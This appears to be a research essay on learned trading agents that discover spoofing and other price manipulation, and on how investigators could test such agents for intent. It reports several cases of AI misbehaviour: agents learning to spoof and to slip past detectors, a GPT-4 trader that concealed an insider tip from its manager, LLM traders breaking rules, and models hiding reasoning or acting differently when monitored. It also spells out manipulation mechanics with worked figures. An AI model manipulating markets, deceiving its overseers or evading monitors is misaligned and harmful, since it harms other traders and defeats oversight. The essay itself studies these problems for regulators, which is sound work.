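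Mizuta ran the full search only once and used the same random numbers in every simulation. The winning list was therefore fitted to one particular market and might have lost money in any other. As Mizuta argues, one success is enough to show that a search for profit can lead to manipulation, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

### An agent that learned to spoof

Mizuta's software could only trade immediately, so it had no means of spoofing. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, used a simulated market in which an agent could also place orders that waited in the book. It had three kinds of other trader:

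- 500 placed bids and offers at random around a private valuation.
- 500 traded when the price differed from their own estimate of the share's value.
- 10 fast traders predicted short-term price changes from the balance of orders in the book.

A false order could directly mislead only the ten order-book traders. To check that spoofing would be profitable, Byrd first wrote a program that bought shares, placed bids slightly below the best bid, waited for others to push the price up, then sold the shares and cancelled the bids. The program made a profit, mainly at the expense of the order-book traders.

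Byrd then replaced this program with an agent that used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. For each situation, the agent keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. It received yes-or-no facts, such as whether it owned shares, had unfilled orders or could meet its profit target by selling. It could buy a fixed quantity at the available price, bid slightly below the market, refresh that bid, sell its shares, cancel its orders or do nothing. Its reward was its gain or loss in dollars whenever it sold, minus a small charge for each request it sent to the exchange.

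None of these actions is spoofing by itself. To detect spoofing, Byrd trained a neural network, called a recognizer, on the orders of the hand-written spoofer and of honest simulated traders. It scored every sequence of 20 actions from 0 to 1, with a high score meaning that the sequence resembled spoofing. It made 37 mistakes in about half a million test sequences.

After ten simulated days of training, the agent's average score was 0.755, and most of its profit came from the order-book traders. Byrd concluded that it had learned to spoof. A restricted version, which could only buy immediately, sell or wait, scored almost zero and earned far less. *The Agentic Regulator*, which Byrd co-wrote, describes a simulated trader that began spoofing unprompted. That account is based on this experiment, so it is not separate evidence.

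The agent put the strategy together itself, but Byrd had provided favourable conditions. The hand-written version had confirmed that the available actions were enough for spoofing, and the market contained traders who would respond to spoofing. The agent's messages also reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the order-book traders' messages took at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long.

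### Steering the agent away from spoofing

Byrd next used the recognizer to discourage spoofing, in two ways. One was to reduce the reward for profitable sales:

adjusted reward = profit × (1 − recognizer's score)

A profit of $100 would count as $20 if the preceding actions scored 0.8. The other method left the rewards unchanged. The recognizer scored each possible action together with the previous 19 actions, and the program made the agent less likely to choose the high-scoring ones.

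| Agent | Average recognizer score | Average daily profit | Average daily result for an order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to buying, selling or waiting | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| All actions, no guidance | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| All actions, reduced rewards | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| All actions, adjusted choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

The last column leaves out the order-book trader nearest the exchange, which Byrd reported separately. With that trader included, the ten order-book traders together lost about $7 million a day in the unguided agent's market. The agent received less than 1% of this, and nearly all the rest went to the other thousand traders. A spoofer's profit can therefore be much smaller than the losses it causes.

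Guidance cut the agent's profit by about two-thirds. The true reduction may be larger, because the unguided agent in this comparison placed bids for 2,500 shares, and it earned more, $120,997 a day, with bids for 1,500 shares.

Byrd describes the guided agents as profitable without spoofing, but the table gives some reason to doubt this. They earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent, and the order-book traders lost almost 50 times as much to them. The additional actions may have allowed more profitable honest trading, but the guided agents may also have found ways to mislead the order-book traders without the recognizer detecting it. The recognizer used only whether each action was an order or a cancellation and whether it was on the buy or sell side, not its price or size. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour that the recognizer detects.

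The recognizer also had an easier task than a court does. Its honest examples came from the three kinds of simulated trader and an honest version of the hand-written program. It did not have to distinguish a spoofer from a market maker who cancels large bids for good reasons.

*The Agentic Regulator* describes another experiment, in which an order-placing model learned to disguise spoofing as market making while a second program tried to detect the spoofing. Eventually, the model could escape detection only by switching to genuine market making. This result is encouraging, but with a weaker detector the model might have learned only to hide its spoofing better.

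Byrd recommends that regulators encourage or require firms to use such guidance. One reason is that the CFTC excludes reckless conduct from spoofing, so the owner of an agent that inadvertently learns to spoof may not be in breach of the ban.

### When spoofing is the best strategy

Byrd's result came from one kind of learning in one simulated market. Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2023), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked when spoofing would be the best strategy for a market maker, whichever algorithm searched for it. At each step, their market maker can place a small or large order at the best bid or offer, trade one share immediately, or do nothing. Any unfilled order disappears before the next step. The algorithm tries to maximise the long-term total of:

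change in wealth − α × (number of shares held)²

The constant α measures how much the market maker dislikes the risk of holding shares. Because the number of shares is squared, holding ten carries a hundred times the penalty of holding one.

The market maker's chance of a fill depends on the balance of orders at the touch. The book is buy-heavy if the best bid has more than twice the volume of the best offer, and sell-heavy if the reverse is true. The researchers estimated these chances from Nasdaq data for April 2023:

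| Order at the best price | Filled within 5 seconds: sell-heavy book | Neutral book | Buy-heavy book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, offer | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| Cisco, bid | 19% | 10% | 7% |
| Microsoft, offer | 56% | 58% | 63% |
| Microsoft, bid | 61% | 57% | 56% |

Suppose a market maker holds more Cisco shares than she wants, and the book is sell-heavy. She could offer one share in each of the next two five-second periods. If the book stayed sell-heavy, her chance of selling it would be about 13%. She could instead display a large bid in the first period, which in the model always makes the book buy-heavy, and offer her share in the second, when her chance of selling would be 18%. But there is a 19% chance that someone would sell to her in the first period, leaving her with even more shares. Under the best strategy, she therefore spoofs more often when she is more willing to hold shares.

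Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing is the best strategy for some values of α if the chances of a fill follow the pattern in the table. As the book becomes more buy-heavy, offers must become more likely to fill and bids less likely. Offers must also be more likely to fill than bids in a buy-heavy book, and less likely in a sell-heavy one. Every Nasdaq share they examined met these conditions. Any algorithm that finds the best strategy will then spoof if its developer chose one of those values of α, even if the developer never considered spoofing.

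The proof is stronger than a single simulation because it does not depend on a lucky search, but it does depend on how other traders react to the large order. The Nasdaq figures mostly describe moments when the book was unbalanced for ordinary reasons, and traders may react less to an imbalance that comes from one order. The researchers found that their conditions still held if the large order only sometimes tilted the book, as long as it meaningfully raised the chance of a tilt.

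Their definition of spoofing is also broader than the legal one. It covers any large order followed in the next step by an order on the opposite side, a sequence that an honest market maker might produce. In their Amazon example, spoofing was the best strategy only when the market maker did better if the large order filled, because she could quickly resell the share at a profit. That is hard to describe as bidding with the intent to cancel before execution. The Cisco example is closer to ordinary spoofing, since for some values of α the market maker did better if the large order did not fill.

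The researchers also studied two market makers who both used learning algorithms. When the algorithms learned while trading, they came to coordinate. One placed large orders that created an imbalance, and the other took advantage of it. An investigator who looked for the suspect order and the opposite-side order in the same account would miss this coordination.

### Manipulation with real trades

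An agent can also manipulate prices with orders that it executes. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulated a trader with a stake in a benchmark, a published figure calculated from market prices that determines payments on other contracts. The paper used deep reinforcement learning, which relies on neural networks, to generate some of the trader's strategies. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained significantly more from the benchmark. Its stake already gave it a reason to move the price, so it only had to learn how. An investigator who examined only that market would see a trader losing money for no obvious reason.

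In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) give their trader no outside stake. It starts with no shares and must end with none, a sequence called a round trip. On average, it can therefore profit only from the effect of its own trades on the price, not from holding shares while the price rises for other reasons.

Their model separates two effects of a trade. Permanent impact changes the market price for everyone afterwards. Temporary impact makes the current trade more expensive for the person making it. If *v* is the quantity traded, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, then:

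- new market price = old market price + *f*(*v*) + random movement
- price of this trade = old market price + *κv*
- *f*(*v*) = *θv*^*δ* for a purchase, and −*θ*|*v*|^*δ* for a sale

The constants *θ* and *κ* set the strength of the permanent and temporary impact. The exponent *δ* determines how permanent impact grows with trade size. If *δ* is 1, impact is linear, so a trade four times as large moves the price four times as far. If *δ* is 0.5, the same trade moves the price twice as far.

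A round trip can then be profitable because several small purchases raise the price by more than one large sale lowers it. In this invented example, the price starts at $100, quantities are in thousands of shares, *θ* is 1, *κ* is 0.6 and *δ* is 0.5. The trader buys 250 shares four times and then sells all 1,000. The table leaves out random price movements.

| Trade | Market price before | Price of the trade | Market price after |
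|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 250 | $100.00 | $100.15 | $100.50 |
| Buy 250 | $100.50 | $100.65 | $101.00 |
| Buy 250 | $101.00 | $101.15 | $101.50 |
| Buy 250 | $101.50 | $101.65 | $102.00 |
| Sell 1,000 | $102.00 | $101.40 | $101.00 |

The purchases cost $100,900 and the sale brings in $101,400, a profit of $500. The purchases raise the price by a total of $2, while selling the same number of shares lowers it by only $1.

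With linear impact, the same trades would lose $125. The expected profit on any round trip would then be (*θ*/2 − *κ*) times the sum of the squared quantities. This is negative when *κ* is more than half of *θ*, as it is here and in the researchers' experiments, so no sequence of trades could be profitable on average.

The designers had therefore built a profitable manipulation into the market, and they tested whether an agent could find it without knowing the formula. They chose a *δ* of 0.1, which makes price impact far from linear. A trade 15 times as large as another moves the price only about 31% further. They cite empirical research to support non-linear impact, but that research mainly concerns the immediate effect of individual trades, and their model also needs the permanent effect to be non-linear.

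### When learning beats a fitted model

The agent learned from 500 practice episodes of 21 steps each. It received only the time, its current holding and the market price. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a more conventional method, which used the correct formula but had to estimate *θ*, *κ* and *δ* from a sample of simulated trades. A third method had the true values. They tested the strategies in 1,000 new simulations at each of three levels of volatility, the size of the random price movements. The table gives average profit in ten-thousandths of the model's unit of money:

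| Method | Low volatility (0.002) | Intermediate (0.003) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent, 500 episodes | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Fitted model, 500 executions | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Fitted model, 5,000 executions | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Numerical optimiser with the true values | 23 | 25 | 48 |

At intermediate volatility, the agent did better than the fitted model, even though the model had ten times as much data. The model failed because random price movements obscured the effect of the trades. With 500 executions, it estimated *δ* at 0.79 instead of 0.1, so it chose the wrong quantities. The agent was the only method in the table with a statistically significant profit at this level. The optimiser earned five times as much on average, but its results varied too much for 1,000 simulations to rule out chance.

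At low volatility, the model fitted to 5,000 executions estimated the constants well enough to beat the agent, but the one fitted to only 500 still lost money. At the highest volatility, which the researchers had based on Microsoft's share price in April 2018, neither the agent nor the optimiser made a statistically significant profit. The agent therefore succeeded only in markets much calmer than the one the researchers considered realistic.

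The study's setup also steered the agent towards this pattern more than the title suggests. The agent's reward at each step was the market price times the quantity bought, minus a trading cost, so it favoured buying regardless of what happened to the price later. When the researchers reversed the sign of the price-times-quantity term, the agent sold first instead. The round-trip rule forced it to close its position in the last step. Under the model's formula, a trader who bought equal amounts in the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last would earn at most about 0.0005 on average, the same as the agent earned at low and intermediate volatility. The agent seems to have learned a good quantity to trade, while the reward and the rule largely determined the pattern.

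This kind of manipulation would leave none of the evidence that investigators look for in spoofing cases. Every order trades, so there are no suspicious cancellations or low fill rates, and the US ban on spoofing does not apply. An authority would have to rely on broader laws against manipulation and explain why a series of ordinary purchases and sales was unlawful.

### An agent that posts on social media

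Some agents can influence other traders without using the order book. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), an agent traded while a simulator replayed historical Nasdaq orders. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative to be about the company. A language model, Llama 3.2, then wrote a social media post expressing the chosen sentiment. Another simulated trader read a sample of recent posts, judged their mood, and traded accordingly.

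The agent's reward was the percentage change in its portfolio's value. Byrd did not tell it to mislead anyone or explain what its two choices meant. The agent's average profit across nine securities rose 50%, from about $533 without posts to $803 with them. The trader who read the posts lost 14% more.

These results cover only the periods on which the agent had trained. Profits also varied widely between trials, typically by well over $1,000, and there were only about 20 trials for each security, so part of the improvement may be due to chance. A higher profit also does not show that the posts were misleading, because an agent that buys a share and praises it may be expressing a view consistent with its trades. A better test would compare the tone of each post with what the agent did next. Repeatedly praising shares just before selling them would look much more like a pump and dump.

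Even honest use of such a system would carry some risk. One post falsely stated that someone had sold 10,000 shares within minutes. The language model had invented this detail, so the market received a false statement that the trading agent had not chosen.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

None of these studies documents a learned agent manipulating a real market. Some used real data, but historical orders cannot react to a new trader. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which adds language-model traders to such tests, also simulates the market's response to their orders.

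The simulated victims are unusually easy to exploit. In Byrd's first experiment, the order-book traders followed the same rule however much they lost, whereas a real firm would probably change its program or stop trading. Simulated traders who ignore the order book cannot be deceived directly, so Gu et al. (2024) included some who use it to predict prices. But some real traders also react predictably, and Coscia's strategy relied on this.

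The restricted sets of actions could bias the results in either direction. With only six or seven actions to choose from, an agent may quickly find a manipulative sequence, particularly if the designer has included large orders that cancel themselves. A real trading system can vary the price, size and timing of every order, which gives it far more to search through but also more ways to manipulate the market.

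Most of the rewards also left out fines, legal costs and the loss of a trading licence. Martínez-Miranda and colleagues found that large enough fines made honest trading the best strategy, but their model fined every manipulative action. A firm that wanted to train its agent this way would first need a reliable way to recognise manipulation, a problem Byrd's recognizer only partly solved.

These studies document no case of a learned agent manipulating a real market, but that is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. An outsider who linked suspicious orders to a particular firm would still need to know whether the firm's software had learned the behaviour or a person had programmed it.

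## Testing a learned agent for purpose

An investigator who traces suspicious orders to a learned agent still has to find out why the agent placed them. Most of the evidence that has helped convict human spoofers is weaker against such an agent, because it depends on someone having had a plan. But the investigator can run the agent again in the same situation with one thing changed, which nobody can do with a person.

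### How the usual evidence carries over

The pattern of orders shows what a learned agent does just as well as it shows what a person does. An investigator with a copy of the agent can also generate thousands of new episodes instead of selecting from those that happened. But repetition is weaker evidence of purpose in an agent than in a person. When Sheth, one of the Mizuho traders, made the same offer three times in 40 seconds, he decided to do so three times. An agent that has stopped learning may just respond the same way to the same inputs, so its thousandth identical episode adds very little to the first.

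Comparisons with other traders become less reliable if many firms train agents on similar data to earn similar rewards. Cartea and colleagues proved that spoofing can be the best strategy for a market-making algorithm with certain settings, so several firms' agents might learn it independently, which would make spoofing look normal in such a comparison. It may be better to compare the agent's behavior with how it behaves in a market where spoofing would be unprofitable.

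Implausible explanations counted heavily against the Mizuho traders, because people usually know their own reasons and tend to invent others when they have something to hide. A reinforcement-learning agent produces no explanations, while a language model can produce one for any order when asked. That explanation may have had nothing to do with the order, so a false one is weak evidence of concealment. The firm's explanation is more useful, because investigators can test it. If the firm claims that its agent bids for 200 contracts to try to buy them at a bargain price, investigators can simulate a seller approaching that price and see whether the agent leaves the bid in place.

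Code was some of the best evidence against Coscia because anyone could read its cancellation rules. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out that programmers of some older AI agents wrote the agents' intentions directly into the code. A neural network consists mostly of numbers adjusted during training, with no written statement of purpose among them. The code around the network is still worth reading because it contains the reward, the list of permitted actions and any limits on order size.

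Testimony loses more of its value than other evidence when the trading agent is learned. Coscia's programmer could testify that Coscia had asked for a decoy, but the developers of a learned agent may truthfully say that they asked only for profit. They can describe what they noticed during testing, which is evidence of what they knew, but they may be no better able than an outsider to explain why the agent placed a particular order.

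In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, Ashton (2021) quotes an English trial judge who told a jury that they could not "take the top of a man's head off" to see what he had intended. Ashton argues that people can look inside an algorithm. This is useful only if they know what they are looking for.

### Defining intention for software

Several researchers have defined intention without requiring a human mind. Their definitions share the idea that an agent intends an effect if it would have acted differently had its action not been needed to produce that effect.

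Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, describe an agent by the actions open to it, its beliefs about what each would cause, and a utility, or numerical value, for each possible result. If the agent takes action *a*, it intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* when both of these conditions hold:

1. Expected utility of *a* ≤ expected utility of the best alternative, with *O* fixed as *a* would have left it.
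2. No smaller set of outcomes within *O* meets the first condition.

In other words, if the agent could have had *O* anyway, it would have had no reason to prefer *a*. In their example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and loses 200 if he goes to jail. Suppose the bomb is certain to work and he puts the chance of jail at 10%. Planting it is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, so Louis would not plant the bomb. He therefore intends to kill Rufus. Sibella's death has no bearing on his choice, so it is a side effect.

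The second condition covers people who act for several reasons. If Louis gains 50 from each death, the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, so Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. He would decide against it only if both deaths were certain. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count both deaths as intended, whereas a test that considered one death at a time would count neither.

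The same arithmetic works for a trading agent. Suppose an agent holds ten contracts, which it could sell immediately at $100.00, and offers them at $100.10. It gains $100 if the offer fills. The offer has a 40% chance of filling on its own, and a 90% chance if the agent also displays a bid for 200 contracts at $99.90. The large bid has a 1% chance of filling. If it fills, a spoofing agent, which has no use for the 200 contracts, would lose $2,000, while a market-making agent, which values them at $100.05, would gain $3,000.

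| Situation | Spoofing agent: with large bid | Without | Market-making agent: with large bid | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The large bid helps the offer to fill | $70 | $40 | $120 | $40 |
| The offer has a 90% chance of filling either way | $70 | $90 | $120 | $90 |
| The offer has a 40% chance of filling either way | $20 | $40 | $70 | $40 |

The spoofing agent places the large bid only when the bid helps its offer to fill, because otherwise the bid is just a risk. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the agent therefore intended to affect the sale. The market-making agent places the bid in all three situations, because the chance of a bargain is worth $30 by itself.

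Strictly, the market-making agent also intended its bid to affect its sale. It had two reasons to bid, to buy the contracts and to help its sale, and either would have been enough. An investigator therefore has to test for the intent that the law prohibits, which under the US spoofing ban is the intent to cancel the bid. An agent that is willing to buy the 200 contracts does not have that intent merely because its bid also helps it sell.

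Findings of intent also depend on which alternatives are considered. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intended both results if the alternative was not working, but only to impress her if the alternative was another job at the same pay. For a suspected spoofer, the natural alternative is placing the same small sell order without the large bid. Using not trading at all as the alternative would mix her reasons for selling with her reasons for placing the large bid.

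Ashton starts from criminal law instead, and defines four kinds of intent that could apply to an algorithm:

- **Direct intent:** the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe the result, foresaw that its action might cause it, and aimed at it.
- **Means-end intent:** the agent also intends any step that its aim requires.
- **Oblique intent:** the agent intends a side effect that it regards as almost certain if it achieves its aim.
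- **Ulterior intent:** the agent is committed to doing something later if particular circumstances arise.

Means-end intent fits spoofing well. A spoofing agent aims to get a better price on its small order, and it can keep the gain only by cancelling the large order before anyone trades with it, so it intends the cancellation. Ulterior intent covers the timing, since liability under US law depends on what the trader intended when placing the order. If an agent has stopped learning, its future responses are already fixed, so an investigator can start it from the moment after it placed the large order, present it with different events, and see whether it would let the order fill in any of them.

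Oblique intent is too broad a test for spoofing. It covers results that a person knows are nearly certain but does not aim for. Ashton's example is a man who bombs an aircraft for the insurance money, knowing that the passengers will die if the bomb goes off. He is still culpable, although their deaths are a side effect. But near-certainty cannot be enough for spoofing, because honest market makers also expect to cancel most of their orders. Ashton's definition of direct intent is also too broad, because an agent can count as aiming at a result if it had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Any trader who displays a large bid could have displayed a smaller one, and so could count as aiming to push up the price.

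Ashton's definitions are also hard to apply because they depend on what the agent foresees. Many reinforcement-learning agents, including the one that learned to spoof in Byrd's experiment, estimate how much reward an action will bring without predicting how other traders will react. Such an agent may have no forecast for an investigator to find. Ashton also doubts that an agent intends the results of actions it takes at random early in training to learn what they do. If an agent continues to experiment in a real market, its log should therefore record which orders were experiments.

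### Inferring intention from behaviour

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent by behaviour, which avoids the need to find beliefs inside the agent. Under this definition, an agent intended an outcome if it changes what it does once someone guarantees that outcome. The paper proves that this gives the same answer as a definition based on the agent's own beliefs and utility if the agent always finds the best response to a change and alters its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents meet these conditions only approximately.

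Ward and colleagues use the example of CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin, even though its developers had rewarded it for doing so. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course. Similarly, an agent rewarded for profit may have learned a habit that usually brings profit, so its reward alone does not show what it is pursuing.

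Cano Córdoba and colleagues offer a measure for use after something has gone wrong. It compares the agent with the strategies that were most and least likely to bring about the event:

intention quotient = (agent's probability − lowest probability) ÷ (highest probability − lowest probability)

The denominator is the scope of agency, which is how much difference any strategy could have made. If it is small, the quotient means little. In that case, Cano Córdoba and colleagues generate similar scenarios in which the agent had more influence. They tested the method on simulated traffic collisions, but it is easy to adapt to trading orders.

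Suppose the event is a large bid leaving the order book unfilled. In a quiet market this might happen between 97% and 99% of the time, depending on the strategy, so the scope of agency is only 0.02. Now suppose a seller is trading down towards the bid. The best strategy for avoiding a fill succeeds 98% of the time and the worst 40%, so the scope is 0.58. An agent that avoids a fill 95% of the time beats the worst strategy by 0.55, so its quotient is 0.55 ÷ 0.58, or 0.95. A market maker that usually leaves its bid in place, and avoids a fill 55% of the time, has a quotient of 0.26.

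A high quotient shows that the agent behaves as if it wanted to avoid a fill, but not why. A cautious market maker that withdraws whenever a large seller appears would also score highly. To distinguish such a market maker from a spoofer, an investigator has to find out whether the agent would still have placed the bid if the bid could not move the price.

### The replay test

These definitions suggest a practical test:

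1. Recover the agent as it was on the day, including its settings and any memory of earlier trading.
2. Run it in a simulator where other traders respond to displayed orders, and check that it repeats the pattern from the real market.
3. Replay the same outside events with that response switched off, so that a large order can still fill but no longer moves the price.
4. Train new agents from scratch with the original reward, some with the response on and some with it off.
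5. Compare how often each agent places large orders, how big they are, and whether it leaves them in place when someone is about to trade with them.

With the response off, a large order has to be worth placing for its own sake, as in the bottom row of the table of profits above. The investigator has to retrain the agent because one that has stopped learning may not adjust to the change. Training also involves chance, so the investigator needs many new agents trained with the response on and many trained with it off. If 20 agents trained with it on placed large opposite-side orders in 30% of episodes, and 20 trained with it off did so in 2%, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

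| Original agent with the response off | New agents trained with the response off | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stops placing large orders | Do not learn to place them | The agent placed them to move prices |
| Keeps placing them | Do not learn to place them | Training rewarded the effect on prices, and the agent now places them out of habit |
| Keeps placing them | Learn to place them | The orders have another purpose, such as buying cheaply |
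| Stops placing them | Learn to place them | Unclear; the agent may be reacting to an unfamiliar market |

The habit result is probably the most likely one for a simple reinforcement-learning agent that spoofs, and it is the hardest to classify. Such an agent would not meet Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, because it does not adapt when large orders stop moving prices. But it would not have learned to spoof if large orders had never moved prices. This result would give a firm or regulator all the information it needed to decide whether to switch the agent off, but it might not be enough for a court to decide whether there was intent.

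A result in the agent's favour may not clear it completely, because large orders can have other unlawful purposes, such as slowing down an exchange's systems. Results can also be mixed. If the agent's typical large bid fell from 200 contracts to 60, the original bid would seem to have been partly genuine and partly exaggerated.

Mizuta's search with fixed prices was a simple version of the retraining step, and it produced no pump and dump. But that test was entirely simulated, and an agent that has traded in a real market is harder to test.

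The most serious problem is that the simulator may be wrong. *TradeGauntlet* shows how hard it is to simulate the market's response to orders. It estimated how prices follow order-book imbalance from five Nasdaq stocks on a single day in 2012, then displayed orders in a different simulator, in which prices move only because other simulated traders react. A small order near the best price moved the market by about the amount the estimates implied. An order six times as large should have moved it more, but did not. A simulator that exaggerates the effect of large orders could teach new agents to spoof when the real market would not have. The check in step 2 gives some protection, but a simulator can reproduce an agent's past orders and still be wrong about how the market would have behaved without them.

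An honest agent may also benefit from price moves it didn't intend to cause. If its bids no longer help it sell in the replay, it may carry less stock and so bid for less, and its orders would shrink much as a spoofer's would. The investigator should therefore give the result more weight if the agent also withdraws its large orders when they are about to be filled.

The agent may have changed since the event. *The Agentic Regulator* argues that a single check before launch is inadequate for systems that keep learning, and a test after the event has the same problem. An agent that has traded for another year may have lost the behaviour or only recently acquired it. Without a copy of the agent saved on the day of the event, retraining can show only what agents of that kind tend to learn.

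With language models, the test itself may change the behaviour. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate a French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that they already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. Applied mechanically, their definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach them. They suggest instead that the added sentence may have made the model recognise what the text was or changed which of its goals took priority. Similarly, telling a language model that displayed orders do not affect prices might alert it that somebody is worried about spoofing. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Changing the simulated market without telling the model is safer.

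### What TradeGauntlet found

*TradeGauntlet* ran two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with the response to displayed orders both on and off, although it was not designed to test intent. There were 1,680 sessions, 1,440 of them with Haiku. In each session, the model made one decision a minute for twelve minutes. Its task was either to buy 40 lots at a low price or to make a market by quoting on both sides. Some sessions included a one-sentence reminder about conduct, and some had controls that could reject an order before it reached the market.

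The surveillance rules covered several patterns resembling spoofing and layering, as well as self-matches, in which a trader's new order trades with one of its own waiting orders. Every alert was for a self-match during market making. Sonnet matched with itself in 10 of 30 sessions when it had neither a reminder nor controls, and in 2 of 30 with the reminder. Haiku did so in 3 of 240 sessions without controls. When either model was making a market, switching the response on or off had no detectable effect on its alerts or completed trades.

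This is mildly reassuring, because a model that relied on moving prices should have traded differently when it could not move them. However, *TradeGauntlet* compared alerts and completed trades, not the size of the displayed orders. A model also has little opportunity to discover a strategy in twelve decisions, and neither model had trained in the simulator. We can therefore infer little from the results about an agent that a firm has trained for months to maximise profit.

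There were no alerts with the controls on, because the controls rejected any order that would have caused a self-match. They also reduced Sonnet's completed two-sided trades by about 15%. The absence of alerts does not show that the models had changed, so an investigator who receives a clean surveillance record from a firm should also ask for the rejected orders.

To measure how much a strategy gained from moving prices, the designers compared its final wealth in two runs with the same outside events:

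gain from the response = wealth with the response on − wealth with it off

Measuring how much an agent gained from the market's response did not identify manipulation, so it is not a reliable shortcut to the replay test. The designers also ran simple scripts that traded legitimately, and one of them, a patient market maker, gained an average of 10.7 tick-lots per session (a tick-lot is one price step on one lot) when the response matched the Microsoft data. The manipulative strategies that the designers' search had selected gained less under the same response, which reduced their losses but did not make them profitable. Because an honest trader may profit from a response that it did nothing to provoke, an investigator should compare the agent's orders in the two markets.

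*TradeGauntlet* also found that traders can evade fixed surveillance rules. A detector trained on examples flagged all 2,400 sessions of the manipulative strategies that had escaped the rules, but its training examples included strategies of the same type, so it might miss others. It also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a legitimate large market maker, though none of 400 sessions by other legitimate scripts. If 1 in 100 sessions by large market makers were manipulative and the detector caught every one, about 94% of its alerts on such traders would still be false.

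Language models also have weaknesses as detectors. In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked four models to identify spoofing and other kinds of manipulation in invented trading records. Unlike real exchange records, these contained account names that hinted at each trader's role. When they replaced those names with neutral ones, the models' scores on a measure combining missed cases and false alarms fell by 8 to 18 percentage points.

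### Rewards, instructions and training records

The reward is the nearest equivalent to the instructions Coscia gave his programmer. Some rewards would be strong evidence against the person who wrote them. Suppose a developer gives an agent a bonus whenever its small order fills and a penalty whenever any part of its large order fills. A developer who wanted the large order to trade would have no reason to include that penalty. A reward based only on profit is much weaker evidence, since nearly every trading firm wants profit.

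A reward can also steer an agent towards a pattern that isn't written into it. The bias towards buying did this in Tsaknaki and colleagues' experiment, as did the risk setting in Cartea and colleagues' model. An investigator who only reads the reward may miss such effects, but can find them by changing the reward and retraining the agent.

Training records can show when a behaviour appeared and whether anyone noticed it. Suppose a firm trains 50 agents, and six of them repeatedly display large orders and cancel them after small ones fill. Those six earn three times as much as the rest, and the firm launches one of them. If the developers ranked the agents by profit alone, they may not have known how that agent made its money, but they would find it harder to claim ignorance if they had opened a chart of its cancellations before choosing it. An investigator can also run the replay test on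 copies saved at different stages of training to find out when the large orders began to depend on moving the price.

For a language model, the written instructions matter as much as the reward. In *ReguSim*, Luo and colleagues gave models $100,000 of simulated money and varied their instructions. A program checked every order against trading rules and against the money and shares available. The rules covered matters such as price limits and reselling shares on the day of purchase, not spoofing. Among the three models with enough data, it rejected these shares of their orders:

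| Model | Cautious personality | Aggressive personality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| Claude Fable | 9.2% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 9.0% | 28.8% |

All three also had more orders rejected when told to maximise profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. Each instruction came with different simulated prices, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Still, a request to be aggressive, which many people would consider innocent, coincided with more rule-breaking. A firm's instructions may therefore have contributed to misconduct even if the firm did not ask for it. An investigator can check this by giving the same agent different instructions in the same market.

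A model may refuse an open request to manipulate the market. *TradeGauntlet* asked Sonnet to devise a spoofing strategy that would escape its rules, and the model refused all 240 times. The paper tried only one model and one wording.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and a firm can store that reasoning with the orders as possible evidence of intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring such reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that this monitoring may not remain possible.

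In an early demonstration in 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as a trader at a simulated firm. It traded on an inside tip and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Its private reasoning, which the manager could not see, referred to the tip and came close to a confession.

More recent findings make it harder to rely on such records. Ifeng reports that AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing down any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models AISI tested managed only six-minute problems. A basic spoofing cycle is much simpler than a 40-minute problem, so a current model could probably plan one without writing anything incriminating.

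AISI also found that newer models were better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It gave no figures for how often models leave content out without being told to. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

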